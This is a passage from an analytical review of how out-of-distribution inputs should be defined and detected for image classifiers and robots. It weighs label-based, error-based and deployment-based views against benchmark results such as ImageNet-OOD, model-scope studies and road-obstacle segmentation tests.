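The network trained on styles could barely detect new objects, and the other 14 detectors that the researchers tried on it did no better. How finely the data were labeled had a similar effect. The AUROC for recognizing unseen dog breeds was 0.514 when the researchers merged 100 breeds into a single class "dog" beside 99 other classes, and 0.740 when each breed had its own label. This comparison is less controlled, because the second network was not trained on the 99 other classes.

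These experiments show what a detector built on a classifier can find, but they don't establish what "OOD" means. A model of the unlabeled images might well detect the new objects. Long and colleagues nevertheless conclude that an unseen breed of dog is a fair OOD example for ImageNet, whose labels include many breeds, but inappropriate for CIFAR-10, which has the one label "dog". The label view gives the same answer about breeds, since an unseen breed of dog is still a dog. The two positions differ when a class is truly new but training on the labels did not prepare the network to detect it. Li and colleagues' network, trained only on airplanes, cats and trucks, could not pick out dogs. Dogs were outside its label set, so on the label view this was a failure of detection and not a badly chosen test.

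### Tests that separate the two shifts

If covariate shift does not make an input OOD, a test should not reward a detector for finding that shift. Many early tests did, because one dataset counted as in-distribution and every other dataset counted as OOD.

Yang, Wang and colleagues (2021), in *Semantically Coherent Out-of-Distribution Detection*, objected that such tests require a detector to tell CIFAR-10's dogs from the dogs in Tiny-ImageNet, another collection of small photographs. They went through the other datasets, first by class and then image by image, and reclassified as in-distribution every image that showed one of CIFAR-10's ten classes. In Tiny-ImageNet, this affected 1,207 of 10,000 test images. Three existing detectors that had looked nearly perfect on the old split did much worse on the new one. At a 5 percent false-alarm rate, ODIN's power fell from 99.5 to 45 percent, an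 energy-based detector's from 98.4 to 49.4 percent, and MCD's from 99.99 to 31.4 percent.

Part of the drop is what we would expect from a detector that recognized only which dataset an image came from. The in-distribution side now has 11,207 images, so a 5 percent false-alarm rate allows about 560 flags there. Such a detector would place all 560 on the relocated images, flagging 46 percent of them. It would flag about the same share of the other Tiny-ImageNet images, which is close to what ODIN achieved. But its AUROC would have fallen only to about 0.95, whereas ODIN's fell to 0.888, so the two tests probably differed in some other way too, perhaps in how the images were resized.

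Later methods did much better on this benchmark. Averaged over six test datasets, Yang and colleagues' method reached a power of 63.8 percent, and *Uncertainty-Aware Optimal Transport for Semantically Coherent Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2023) reports 91.5 percent. Both methods used extra unlabeled training images from Tiny-ImageNet, a mixture of known and new classes, so their training data included the kind of image that one of the six datasets contains.

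Semantically coherent detection keeps covariate shift small, while full-spectrum detection adds a lot of it and requires the detector to ignore it. In one of the three full-spectrum benchmarks, a network trains on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits. The detector then has to accept digits from two other sources, including 26,032 house numbers from SVHN, and flag letters and pictures of clothing. House numbers were the standard OOD images in the density experiments, but here they are in-distribution because they show digits. Without the extra digits, the largest softmax value detected the letters and clothing with an AUROC of 0.961. Adding them lowered the AUROC to 0.361, so the softmax value usually ranked an in-distribution image as more unusual than a letter or a picture of clothing.

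Yang and colleagues also tried a score that used only the averages and spreads of features in the network's first layer, which mostly reflect style. On the old test it reached 0.998, better than every method that took account of what the image showed. Their own method, SEM, subtracts this style score from a density score computed on the network's last features, in the hope that only the content remains:

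$$\mathrm{SEM}(x)=\log p(x)-\log p(x_n)$$

Here x stands for the last features and xₙ for the style statistics. The subtraction isolates content only if content and style are independent. SEM reached 0.885 on letters and clothing in the full-spectrum test. When X-rays from new hospitals counted as in-distribution, it detected CT scans and bone X-rays with an AUROC of 0.972, against 0.217 for the softmax score. But it reached only 0.525 on CIFAR-10's photographs of animals and vehicles, so it barely distinguished them from chest X-rays.

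ImageNet-OOD, by contrast, is meant to supply new classes with as little change in appearance as possible. It contains 31,807 images from 637 classes, for use with networks trained on the 1,000 classes of ImageNet-1K. Yang and colleagues drew the new classes from the larger collection that ImageNet-1K came from. They removed every class that contains or falls under one of the thousand, such as "frozen dessert", which includes ice cream. They also widened each of the thousand classes as far as possible without overlapping another, and removed any candidate class that fell inside. Then they spent 20 hours choosing classes by hand and another six removing mislabeled images.

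On this dataset the newer detectors lost most of their advantage over the softmax score. Averaged over 13 networks, the softmax score had an AUROC of 0.798, and the best of eight others had 0.807. One of the eight, ASH-B, had beaten the softmax score by 0.055 on an earlier dataset of new classes but was slightly worse here. The researchers also tested whether the detectors could separate ImageNet-OOD from ImageNet-R, which consists of drawings, sculptures and other renditions of known classes. On the label view, detectors should flag only the new classes. All nine scored below 0.5, from 0.480 for the softmax score down to 0.350, so they tended to rate renditions of known classes as further out of distribution than photographs of new classes. Even detectors attached to untrained networks, which had learned nothing about any distribution, flagged blurred images.

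Training did not remove this sensitivity from an ImageNet classifier, although the theory of Long and colleagues predicts that a network stops responding to differences its labels don't require. To test the prediction, they fitted a simple linear rule to the classifier's features, using both in-distribution and OOD images. The rule separated ordinary ImageNet images from corrupted ones with an AUROC of 0.987, and from ImageNet-R with 0.964. A rule of the same kind also reached 0.968 on SSB-hard, a set of new classes close to the old ones, compared with 0.772 for the best ordinary detector. The features therefore contain the information needed to recognize many new classes, but current detectors fail to use it. However, the rule was fitted with labeled OOD examples, which a detector normally lacks.

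### The intended distribution

The label view says which answers are permitted but not which pictures of a bird the system should expect. Kaur, Ji and colleagues (2023), in *Using Semantic Information for Defining and Detecting OOD Inputs*, try to fill this gap. They replace the training distribution D with an intended distribution D_I, which covers everything D covers and more. Their example is a classifier for sitting and flying birds whose training photographs show the sitting birds only in trees. The intended distribution also includes birds sitting on water or snow, so these are in-distribution although training never showed any. A tree without a bird is OOD, even though it looks much like the training data. Formally, the intended inputs are those with

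$$D_I(x)>\varepsilon$$

and an input is OOD when D_I gives a low probability to the part of it that matters for the labels.

To estimate that part, they use a segmentation network, which assigns every pixel either to a class or to the background. The detector averages the softmax values over only the pixels assigned to a class. They tested it on a dataset of waterbirds and landbirds, with pictures of water and land without birds as the OOD images. Their detector scored 98.97, and the best earlier detector scored 41.75. With labels for grey and non-grey hair, and bald men as OOD, the scores were 74.36 and 28.72. The earlier detectors had apparently relied on the background, as one would expect when the background always accompanies the class.

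Kaur and colleagues count a picture as OOD if it is so blurred or dark that it is difficult to label, while on the plain label view a blurred picture of a sitting bird still has the label "sitting bird". Their proposal seems better here, since a classifier can hardly be expected to identify something that people can't make out.

The researchers prove that their estimate approaches D_I, to within an error δ, as the training set grows. They assume that cutting out the relevant part of a training image gives nearly the same distribution as sampling from D_I directly, and most of the argument depends on this assumption. If every sitting bird in the data is in a tree, the photographs fit "sitting bird" and "bird in a tree" equally well. The segmentation network that does the cutting can discard the tree because people taught it, with labeled pixels, that a tree is not part of a bird.

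### Where a list of labels gives no clear answer

A model that estimates an animal's weight from a photograph has no unseen classes, because the correct answer is always a number. Declaring an animal OOD if it weighs more than any animal in the training data would not deal with the airplane, which also has a weight. Defenders can use a broader definition that Yang and colleagues give in the survey, where an input is OOD if the model cannot generalize to it or is not meant to. That definition covers both regression and the airplane, but it requires someone to say what the model is meant to do, so the list of labels no longer decides which inputs are OOD.

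A classifier can also have labels that leave nothing out. The survey mentions a detector for things that are not hot dogs. Suppose a classifier has the two labels "hot dog" and "not hot dog" and was trained on photographs of food. Every image has a correct label in the set, so under this definition nothing could be OOD, including X-rays and pure noise. The natural reply is that "not hot dog" is only the absence of a class, and that the definition should apply only to labels for real kinds of thing. But the definition would then need a further rule for deciding which labels count.

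Coarse labels cause a more practical problem. ImageNet-1K has the class "agaric", a kind of mushroom, which includes the poisonous *Agaricus xanthodermus*. On the label view, a photograph of that species is in-distribution and "agaric" is the correct answer, even if no training image showed the species and the user is deciding what to eat. A defender can fairly reply that the label set is at fault and that a tool for foragers needs finer labels. That defense works when a system's makers designed the labels for the way it is used, but many systems take their labels from a dataset built for another purpose.

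Some images have no clear place even under sensible labels. A network that names scenes needs the background, which is irrelevant to one that names objects. An earlier benchmark treated "basin" as a new class, although many of its pictures would pass for "lakeside", a class in ImageNet-1K. Annotators mislabel images for similar reasons. ImageNet-OOD leaves such cases out. It excludes every class of living thing because its category hierarchy does not record, for example, that cattle are herbivores, so the wolf could never appear in it. This is a reasonable way to build a dataset, and the 637 remaining classes show that the distinction between new and known classes is often clear, but a detector in use cannot exclude ambiguous images like the wolf.

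The view also has a problem when the labels are clear. The object classifier that Long and colleagues trained without Quickdraw correctly labeled 69.4 percent of images in the styles it was trained on, but only 14.5 percent of Quickdraw's sketches. All those sketches show objects from the known classes, so on the label view they are in-distribution and a detector should accept them, even though the classifier mislabels most of them. Defenders of the view would tell the classifier's makers to improve it, since a sketch of a cat still belongs to the class "cat". That is reasonable, but it does not help someone who has to use the classifier before it is improved.

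## The view that the model's errors decide

Someone who has to use a classifier as it stands mainly wants to know which of its answers are wrong. On the error view, a detector should flag the inputs that the classifier gets wrong. The clearest example is the mislabeled daylight cat, which the distribution view and the label view both accept. The detector should also flag the airplane, because neither "cat" nor "dog" is right. Whether it should flag the night cat and the cartoon dog depends on whether the classifier gets them right, and for the wolf the answer still depends on what the makers meant by "dog".

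### Model scope

Guerin et al. start from the purpose of a runtime monitor, which is to stop wrong outputs before they do damage. Write f(x) for the network's answer to an input x and Ω(x) for the correct answer. In these terms, the model scope is

$$\mathcal{D}_f=\{x\in\mathcal{X}\ \mid\ f(x)=\Omega(x)\}$$

A perfect monitor accepts every input in this set and rejects every other. In their account, researchers took up OOD detection as a stand-in for this goal because they assumed that a network is right on inputs like its training data and wrong on all others. But a network may handle unfamiliar inputs correctly and get familiar ones wrong.

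Guerin et al. also object that nobody can say where the training distribution ends. They took a network trained on CIFAR-10 and raised the brightness of the test images step by step. Its accuracy was 0.937 on the unaltered images (factor 1), 0.804 at factor 2, 0.552 at factor 3 and 0.379 at factor 4. At factor 2 the network still gets four images in five right, so flagging them all as OOD would mostly discard correct answers. One could declare a set of images OOD when accuracy on it falls below some limit, say 0.6, which would put the line between factors 2 and 3. They consider such a rule, but point out that OOD would then depend on the network and would apply only to sets of images, not to single images. Model scope needs no such line, since each image is either inside or outside it.

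Someone who defines OOD by origin can reply that if P contains no artificially brightened photographs, then all of them are OOD, and the difficulty of noticing a slight change is a matter of the detector's power. Guerin et al. also point to a finding that even ordinary test images lie outside the convex hull of the training images, the smallest region without dents that contains them all. They conclude that only the training images themselves are unambiguously in-distribution. This is a weak objection to a definition by origin, because a fresh draw from P still came from P even if it lies outside the hull.

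The boundary of model scope is also unclear. At factor 4, one of the dogs in the example has almost vanished into white, and Guerin et al. ask whether it is still a dog. They raise this as a difficulty for detecting unseen classes, but it also affects their own definition, because no one can check whether f(x) equals Ω(x) without knowing Ω(x). For a model that estimates an animal's weight, exact equality would be far too strict. *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* describes the scope more loosely, as the inputs on which the model is "acceptably accurate", which requires someone to choose how accurate is acceptable.

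### What a perfect OOD detector would miss

Guerin et al. tested whether success at OOD detection leads to success at catching errors. They paired each of three training sets (CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and SVHN) with nine OOD datasets. Three contained unseen classes, three contained brightened, blurred or pixelated test images, and three contained adversarial images, which are altered slightly to make the network fail. With two network architectures, this gave 54 cases.

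They first simulated a perfect OOD detector, using their knowledge of where each image came from. They measured its recall, the share of the network's errors that it flagged. When the OOD images belonged to unseen classes, the median recall was below 0.93, and the missed errors were all mistakes on ordinary test images. Recall was even lower for altered and adversarial images, where the perfect detector also rejected many correct predictions.

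For example, suppose the test consists of 10,000 unaltered images and the same 10,000 at brightness factor 3. The network makes 630 errors on the first set and 4,480 on the second. A perfect OOD detector flags the whole second set, so it catches 4,480 of the 5,110 errors, or 88 percent, but also discards 5,520 correct answers.

The figure of 0.93 depends heavily on the mix of inputs, and it probably overstates how useful the OOD detector is. With 10,000 ordinary images and 10,000 images of unseen classes, a network with an accuracy of 0.937 makes 10,630 errors, and a perfect detector catches 94 percent of them. If only one input in a hundred belongs to an unseen class, the same detector on the same network catches about 14 percent, because most of the errors are now on ordinary images. Perfect OOD detection would hardly reduce the number of wrong answers from a system that rarely receives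 new kinds of input.

Guerin et al. then scored six real monitors on how well they separated OOD from in-distribution images, and again on how well they separated wrong answers from right ones. The two scores ranked the monitors differently. A monitor called Outside-the-Box, which draws a box around the features of the training images and rejects whatever falls outside, caught the largest share of errors but had no such lead in catching OOD images. The other five monitors need a threshold, and Guerin et al. used the correct answers to choose the best possible one for each, so these monitors would do worse in use.

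The choice of target also affects how one should build a monitor. The CIFAR-10 network misclassified 127 of its 50,000 training images. These images belong in the sample if the monitor is meant to model the training distribution, but they are examples of what to reject if it is meant to model the network's scope. Leaving them out when fitting Outside-the-Box raised its average recall of errors from 0.75 to 0.77. Average precision, the share of flagged inputs that were errors, stayed at 0.68 after rounding, though a paired test found a slight drop.

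### The same question with larger networks

These were small networks for 32-by-32-pixel images, and the trained versions came from a 2018 paper. Larger networks make fewer ordinary mistakes, which might make the two targets overlap more, but they also handle unfamiliar inputs better, which makes the targets overlap less.

Averly and Chao (2023), in *Unified Out-Of-Distribution Detection*, keep the name "OOD detection" but change what it refers to. In their "model-specific" version, a detector should accept a test example with correct label y if f(x) = y and reject it if f(x) ≠ y. It should therefore reject every input from an unseen class, and accept an image with a covariate shift only if the classifier labels it correctly. They treat two older policies as special cases. Rejecting every shifted image is right for a classifier that labels all in-distribution images correctly and all shifted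 ones incorrectly. Accepting every shifted image, as full-spectrum detection does, is right for a classifier that labels all images of both kinds correctly.

They compared a standard ResNet50 with versions of CLIP, a network trained on images paired with captions. The test images came from two datasets. ImageNet-R contains drawings and sculptures of known classes, and ImageNet-A contains photographs of known classes, chosen because a classifier had confidently mislabeled them. The "flagged" columns give the share of images that a detector based on the largest softmax value rejected at a 5 percent false-alarm rate. All values are percentages.

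| Network | ImageNet-R: correct | ImageNet-R: flagged | ImageNet-A: correct | ImageNet-A: flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet50 | 36.2 | 28.4 | 0.0 | 18.5 |
| CLIP, ResNet50 version | 60.6 | 7.7 | 22.8 | 10.5 |
| CLIP, ViT-B/16 | 77.6 | 5.9 | 50.1 | 10.3 |
| CLIP, ViT-L/14 | 87.7 | 3.9 | 70.7 | 8.8 |

A perfect detector of covariate shift would flag every image in ImageNet-R. For every hundred images, it would discard 36 correct answers from ResNet50 and 88 from the largest CLIP network. So for this kind of input, the gap that Guerin et al. found widens as networks improve.

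The softmax detector flagged only 3.9 percent of ImageNet-R for the largest network, less than the 5 percent of ordinary ImageNet photographs it flagged. This is a complete failure on the distribution view but closer to acceptable on the error view, since only 12.3 percent of the images needed flagging. But the detector was not a good error monitor either. ResNet50 got 63.8 percent of ImageNet-R wrong and the detector flagged 28.4 percent, so it let through at least 35 wrong answers for every hundred images.

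Averly and Chao tried five detectors. The softmax value was the best at separating right from wrong answers on in-distribution images and generally the best on shifted ones, but no detector was consistently best on unseen classes. Errors were usually easier to detect in more accurate networks. An exception was a ResNet50 trained with a newer recipe, which was more accurate than many of the others but whose errors were harder to detect.

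One of their findings is useful even if one rejects the definition. Engineers usually set the threshold so that the detector accepts 95 percent of in-distribution inputs. Averly and Chao instead set it to accept 95 percent of the in-distribution inputs that the network classifies correctly. Misclassified inputs tend to have lower scores, so this allows a stricter threshold, and all five detectors then caught more images of unseen classes. Most of the additional in-distribution images the detectors rejected were ones the network had misclassified.

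*Unexplored Faces of Robustness and Out-of-Distribution* (2024) criticizes the model-specific criterion for exposing problems in existing methods without offering a solution. That is true, but a better criterion does not by itself provide a detection method, and Averly and Chao say they deliberately left out a new detector.

### Failure labels and outlier labels

*A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices* (Jaeger, Lüth and colleagues, 2022) makes the same case by criticizing how detectors are tested. Papers on OOD detection tend to begin by stating that the goal is to catch a classifier's failures. They then test against what Jaeger and colleagues call an outlier label, which records whether an image came from another dataset. The stated goal calls for a failure label, which records whether the classifier got the image wrong. Jaeger and colleagues make an exception for anomaly detection,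 where there may be no task and no labels. This exception would cover the owner of the unlabeled pet photographs, who wants one detector to serve several future models.

Switching to failure labels can make AUROC misleading, because some monitoring methods change how the classifier is trained and therefore which errors it makes. A method might raise AUROC by making the classifier worse, if the added errors are easy to spot. Jaeger and colleagues therefore recommend the area under the risk-coverage curve, or AURC. To calculate it, one finds the error rate for the most confident input, then for the two most confident, and so on through all the inputs, and averages these rates.

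Suppose a classifier gets two of ten inputs wrong. If the two errors have the lowest confidence, the error rate is 0 for the first eight steps, then 1/9, then 2/10, and the average is 0.031. If they have the highest confidence, the average is 0.486. A classifier with a single error, ranked last, scores 0.010. A classifier therefore scores better by making fewer errors and by giving lower confidence to the errors it makes. The measure counts all errors equally, but a hospital or an airline would want to weight them by the harm they cause.

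The choice of measure changed the result of a published comparison, in which ConfidNet had beaten a softmax score averaged over several randomized passes through the network. Jaeger and colleagues confirmed that ConfidNet ranked errors better, but the randomized training had also made the other method's classifier more accurate. By AURC, where lower is better, the averaged softmax score came out ahead on ordinary CIFAR-100 images (0.0670 against 0.0727) and slightly ahead on CIFAR-10.

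Their main experiment compared methods from four research fields, methods that had seldom been tested against one another. The next table gives some of the results for a vision transformer, a type of image network, trained on CIFAR-100. Values are AURC in thousandths. Lower is better, and only values in the same row are comparable.

| Test data | Largest softmax value | Mahalanobis distance |
|---|---|---|
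| Ordinary test images | 14.2 | 21.4 |
| Unseen subclasses of known classes | 70.0 | 158 |
| Corrupted images | 69.0 | 83.4 |
| New classes from CIFAR-10 | 238 | 219 |
| New classes from Tiny-ImageNet | 255 | 222 |
| House numbers from SVHN | 456 | 470 |

The Mahalanobis distance, then the leading OOD method for such networks, improved results on most of the new classes and worsened them elsewhere. Jaeger and colleagues conclude that no published method beat the softmax baseline across a realistic range of failures, and that OOD methods did best only when new classes looked very unlike the old ones. The table doesn't fully support the second conclusion, since for this network the distance did better on the nearby classes of CIFAR-10 and worse on house numbers.

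Earlier comparisons may have underrated the softmax value because of rounding. When a network is very confident, many softmax values round to exactly 1 at the usual 32-bit precision, and the ranking among them is lost. For a vision transformer on CIFAR-10, going to 64 bits raised the AUROC for detecting errors from 0.859 to 0.949.

Bernhardt, Ribeiro and Glocker report similar results in *Failure detection in medical image classification*. No confidence score consistently beat the softmax value at finding errors on in-distribution images, and better OOD detection did not necessarily mean better error detection.

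More recent work partly adopts this view. *OODBench* (2026), a benchmark for models that handle images and text together, describes a gradual shift in OOD research from detecting unseen classes to detecting failures. *Towards Efficient and General-Purpose Few-Shot Misclassification Detection for Vision-Language Models* (2025) still treats errors and outliers as separate targets, but tests one method, designed to find errors, on both. With ImageNet as the training distribution and four other datasets as OOD, the method also accepted 4.48 percentage points fewer OOD images at the usual threshold, while its AUROC rose by only 0.64 points. Progress on one target can therefore help with the other, at least for some methods. The paper notes that the usual ways of adapting vision-language models improve accuracy without necessarily improving outlier detection.

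### What a classifier's score can tell

Li and colleagues make the opposite criticism of these detectors. They want to know whether an input came from a different distribution, and they argue that a classifier's outputs and features measure other things. The outputs indicate whether the network is uncertain which label to assign, and the features indicate whether its internal representation of the input is unusual. Either condition can be true of an in-distribution input and false of an OOD one.

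They also measured how much information the features held about an image's origin. For each of four networks trained on ImageNet, they fitted an "oracle", a linear rule trained on both in-distribution and OOD features, like the one Long and colleagues used. The oracle's score indicates roughly how well a detector could do with those features. On the harder datasets, even the oracle misclassified some images. With features from a much larger network trained on data from across the internet, it still fell more than 5 points short of a perfect AUROC on ImageNet-OOD.

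Li and colleagues call this shortfall irreducible, which is a little too strong, because the oracle could only draw a flat boundary and a curved one might have separated more. But ordinary detectors were well below the oracle, and the next experiment explains part of the gap. The Mahalanobis distance uses every direction in the feature space, including many unrelated to the difference between the two datasets. When the researchers used the OOD data to keep only the most useful directions, the Mahalanobis detector's AUROC rose by more than 10 points on average. For the two vision transformers, this closed nearly all of the gap to the oracle.

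The 32 directions that worked best for ImageNet-OOD made the detector worse at recognizing both texture images and iNaturalist's photographs of plants and animals. An engineer who doesn't know what kind of OOD input to expect therefore can't know which features to keep.

Sometimes a network's features barely distinguish out-of-distribution inputs from the training classes. The network trained on airplanes, cats and trucks had an accuracy of 0.95 on those three classes, but it barely beat chance at picking out dogs because their features overlapped almost entirely with those of the cats.

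A model's outputs are also an unreliable guide to whether an input is out-of-distribution. Many ImageNet photographs show several objects, so more than one label would be correct, and networks classify them with low confidence. These photographs are in-distribution, but output-based scores separated them from ImageNet-OOD with an AUROC of only about 0.6. Pictures of striped textures, which belong to none of ImageNet's classes, produced the same range of confidence as ImageNet's own photographs.

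Better estimates of uncertainty would not solve this problem. Some researchers use epistemic uncertainty, the part that comes from having too little data to settle on one set of network parameters. Li and colleagues point out that as in-distribution data grows without limit, the parameters become certain and this uncertainty disappears for every input, including OOD inputs. It therefore can't be a measure of whether an input is OOD. In a small experiment with three classes, OOD detection got worse as the training data increased.

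Some of this evidence does not count against the error view. A warning on a photograph with several objects is a false alarm if the goal is to detect where an input came from, but it may be useful if the goal is to detect errors. Li and colleagues also report that a language model trained to judge whether one sentence follows from another accepted more than 95 percent of the examples in a second dataset, SNLI, at a 5 percent false-alarm rate. SNLI uses the same three labels as the training data, so on the error view accepting an example is a mistake only if the model mislabels it. The two camps agree more than it seems on evidence of this kind. The softmax value is a reasonable guide to a classifier's errors on its own classes but a poor guide to where an input came from.

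A classifier with no label for the dogs or the striped textures is wrong about every one of them, so an error monitor should flag them all. But the classifier may not contain the information the monitor would need. Someone who accepts the error view as a definition should therefore not assume that the classifier's own outputs and features are enough to detect its errors. A separate model of the inputs might detect the dogs, though no such model has power against every alternative distribution.

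*Mechanistic Interpretability for Learning Assurance of a Vision-Based Landing System* (2026) redefines model scope so that an input is in scope if the network's internal representation contains the meaningful features that its final stage has been shown to rely on. If those features are absent, the system should discard the prediction. The system can check this during a landing, when nobody knows the correct answer. The check should catch an image that looks normal and yields a confident estimate without activating the right features. But the dogs probably activated the features that the three-class network used for cats, so a similar check could pass them. The new definition also separates scope from error, since a network can have all the right features and still compute the wrong number from them.

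### Retraining and harmless alarms

Model scope is specific to one network and changes whenever the network does. According to Averly and Chao's figures, replacing ResNet50 with the largest CLIP network would bring at least 51 of every 100 ImageNet-R images into scope, although the images stay the same. ImageNet-A lies wholly outside ResNet50's scope and mostly inside CLIP's. This is appropriate for a monitor, since a better network needs fewer warnings, but it makes model scope an awkward definition of "OOD". A hospital that retrains its classifier every month would have a new set of OOD scans every month, and before the first classifier existed, nobody could say which scans were OOD.

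If ordinary mistakes count as OOD, detecting OOD inputs perfectly can be at least as hard as the original task. If the cat-and-dog classifier had a perfect error monitor and was used only on pictures of cats and dogs, the user could swap the label whenever the monitor raised an alarm, and every answer would be correct. The argument is weaker with a thousand classes, because an alarm then rules out only one label. Even then, no monitor can be expected to find the errors on ambiguous pictures or to tell a lucky guess from an unlucky one. If the classifier can only guess on night photographs, this view puts about half of them inside the classifier's scope, though nothing in the photographs distinguishes that half. A detector of unfamiliar inputs would flag them all, which seems more useful.

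However, Yang and colleagues, in the study that introduced ImageNet-OOD, examined seven detectors and found that none could reject a large share of unseen classes without also rejecting many corrupted images that the classifier had labeled correctly. Training a classifier to improve detection can also make it less accurate. In outlier exposure, engineers train a network to make low-confidence predictions on a collection of outside images. Li and colleagues found that this improved the detection of most unseen classes but reduced the network's accuracy on images with a covariate shift by more than 10 percent.

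The error view has the stronger case when the goal is to judge a monitor attached to one finished classifier. Users care about whether the classifier fails, and anyone with labeled test data can compute the failure label. But the failure label doesn't determine which test data to use. A monitor that catches 90 percent of errors on daylight photographs may catch few at night, and an engineer has to name the two distributions to report that difference. Guerin et al. themselves recommend including OOD images when testing error monitors, and remark that researchers rarely do so.

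*Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning*, a later paper by a team that includes three of the same four researchers, no longer treats OOD detection as merely a stand-in. It presents two complementary monitors, one for departures from the training data and one for anomalous behavior in the model, and defines them separately so that the term "OOD" stops covering both.

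## The view that the deployment decides

Safety engineers begin with the conditions a system is approved for, because the tests behind the approval are evidence about those conditions only. On the deployment view, an input from outside those conditions is OOD because the argument that the system is safe doesn't apply to it.

Engineers set out that argument in a safety case, a body of documents that links the evidence to the claim that the system is safe enough. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* explains that the descriptions of the environment and the system together define the operational design domain (ODD). The ODD may include limits such as the heaviest rain or the strongest wind in which the system has to work. Engineers then derive requirements for each learned component, such as the one that finds pedestrians.

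Suppose a company builds the cat-and-dog classifier into a pet door that unlocks for cats. It sells the door for suburban homes, for use day and night, with the camera aimed at the doormat. The night cat is inside this domain, although the training photographs show only daylight. The cartoon dog is outside it, because the company never approved the door for pictures that children hold up to the camera. The airplane and, in most suburbs, the wolf are also outside it. The mislabeled daylight cat is inside, and the mistake is an ordinary error of an approved product. If another company uses the same classifier, trained on the same photographs, to sort pictures that people upload, the cartoon dog becomes a normal input.

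### Where the domain and the training data differ

The safety-assurance survey uses four regions to describe the relation between domain and data. W is everything the system could meet, and C, inside it, is the operational design domain. M is the part of C that the model covers. B consists of gaps within M where the model makes errors because of its structure or training. For a car developed for the European market, a Chinese traffic sign lies outside C. A rare European sign that appears in only a few training images lies inside C but outside M.

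The survey draws M inside C, but training data can extend beyond the domain. A manufacturer might train a car's vision network on roads in all weather and then seek approval for dry roads only. A snowy road would then resemble the training data but fall outside the domain.

| | Inside the domain | Outside the domain |
|---|---|---|
| Well covered by training data | Dry road | Snowy road |
| Poorly covered by training data | Rare European sign | Chinese sign |

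The distribution view flags the bottom row and the deployment view flags the right-hand column, so they disagree about the snowy road and the rare sign. The survey favors excluding out-of-domain data from the training set. That would remove the disagreement about snow, but it is hard for anyone who starts from a network that another company trained on a huge collection of images.

An input can also break an assumption behind the approval and still look normal. In one of the survey's examples, a software module reports the temperature in Celsius to a system designed for Fahrenheit. On a mild day the module sends the number 20, which the system interprets as 20 °F, or about −7 °C. If the training data include winters, 20 is an ordinary value, and a detector that uses only that number has no basis for flagging it.

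Listing the physical conditions is not always enough to define the domain either. The survey points out that a robot cleaning a hospital encounters different data from one delivering medical supplies in the same building. Giving the cleaning robot the delivery job would change its purpose but not its surroundings. At the other extreme, a car with full, "level 5" autonomy has the whole world as its domain, so C equals W and no input can be outside the domain, however strange.

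### Robots judged as whole systems

A network's mistake matters only through its effect on what the robot does next. Sinha, Sharma and colleagues (2022), in *A System-Level View on Out-of-Distribution Data in Robotics*, argue that roboticists should therefore ask how OOD inputs affect the competence of the whole system. They imagine a drone that delivers packages in a city. Its vision network is less likely to cause a collision by missing a distant bird of a breed absent from the training data than by missing a nearby tree.

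Sinha and colleagues nevertheless call the bird OOD. It is OOD because it is absent from the training data, and its effect on the drone determines how much the failure matters. I think this is the better way to put it.

 If only harmful inputs counted as OOD, the same picture of the same bird would change category with the drone's speed and distance.

The timing of errors also matters. At high speed, one missed detection can make it impossible to avoid an obstacle, while at low speed a drone may tolerate occasional errors. At night, a vision network trained on daytime images will make errors in one image after another. Engineers usually train such a network on shuffled images from many trips in many kinds of weather, but a vehicle tends to meet only one kind of weather per trip. Even if the training set contains plenty of fog, the images from one foggy trip differ as a group from the training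 distribution, so a test for any difference between batches would raise an alarm on almost every trip.

A robot can also cause the shift by its own behavior. If engineers collect data with a slow, cautious drone and then let it fly aggressively, other drones will react in ways that are not in the data. The drone can sometimes undo such a shift by slowing down.

A change in the mix of tasks alone can also do harm. Sinha and colleagues describe a household robot whose engineers sacrifice sweeping to maximize its average success over ten tasks. Suppose it succeeds 95 percent of the time at nine tasks and 50 percent at sweeping, for a measured average of 90.5 percent. A customer who wants sweeping half the time will get a success rate of 72.5 percent. Every request is familiar to the robot, so a detector that examines requests one at a time won't flag a problem.

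A robot has to act whatever its monitor reports, and the right action depends on the situation. When a drone's vision fails, landing is a sensible response unless the drone is above a busy road. Sinha and colleagues therefore want engineers to design monitors, decision-making and fallback behavior together. Their paper sets out research questions and reports no experiments, so it does not show how much safer such a design would be.

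### Unusual objects and obstacles on the road

Research on driving offers a more direct comparison between the label view and the needs of a deployed system. *SegmentMeIfYouCan* (Chan, Lis and colleagues, 2021) introduced a benchmark with two tracks for networks that assign a class to every pixel of a street scene. Most such networks learn the 19 classes of Cityscapes, a standard collection of street images.

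The anomaly track follows the label view. It has 100 images from the web, and a detector has to find objects anywhere in the picture that fit none of the 19 classes. There are 26 types of these objects, including animals and unknown vehicles. The obstacle track has 327 images and 31 types of object, and it evaluates detectors only on the road. Anything surrounded by road counts as an obstacle, whether or not its class is known, but the drivable surface does not, even where it looks unusual.

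Chan and colleagues added the obstacle track partly because the label view can be hard to apply. It is unclear whether a van or a rickshaw belongs to the class "car", but a driver has to avoid it either way. The two views also conflict over an earlier dataset, LostAndFound, which labels children and bicycles as anomalies although both appear in the Cityscapes training images. This is a mistake on the label view, but a car needs to detect a child on the road. Chan and colleagues removed the images with children and bicycles from their own LostAndFound tests because they were testing methods that look for unfamiliar objects.

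The next table gives results for six methods, all as percentages. AuPRC, the area under the precision-recall curve, summarizes the share of flagged pixels that are correct as a detector flags more of the unwanted ones. The false-alarm rates are for a threshold that catches 95 percent of the unwanted pixels.

| Method | Anomalies: AuPRC | Anomalies: false alarms | Obstacles: AuPRC | Obstacles: false alarms |
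|---|---|---|---|---|
| Largest softmax value | 28.0 | 72.0 | 15.7 | 16.6 |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 28.9 | 69.5 | 3.7 | 50.6 |
| Embedding density | 37.5 | 70.8 | 0.8 | 46.4 |
| Image resynthesis | 52.3 | 25.9 | 37.2 | 4.7 |
| SynBoost | 56.4 | 61.9 | 70.3 | 3.1 |
| Maximized entropy | 85.5 | 15.0 | 85.1 | 0.8 |

The AuPRC values are not directly comparable between tracks, because a random detector's AuPRC roughly equals the share of scored pixels that are unwanted. That share is about 14 percent in the anomaly track and 0.3 percent in the obstacle track. The order of the methods is more informative. Embedding density, which models how the network's features are distributed in Cityscapes, beat the softmax value on anomalies and came last on obstacles.

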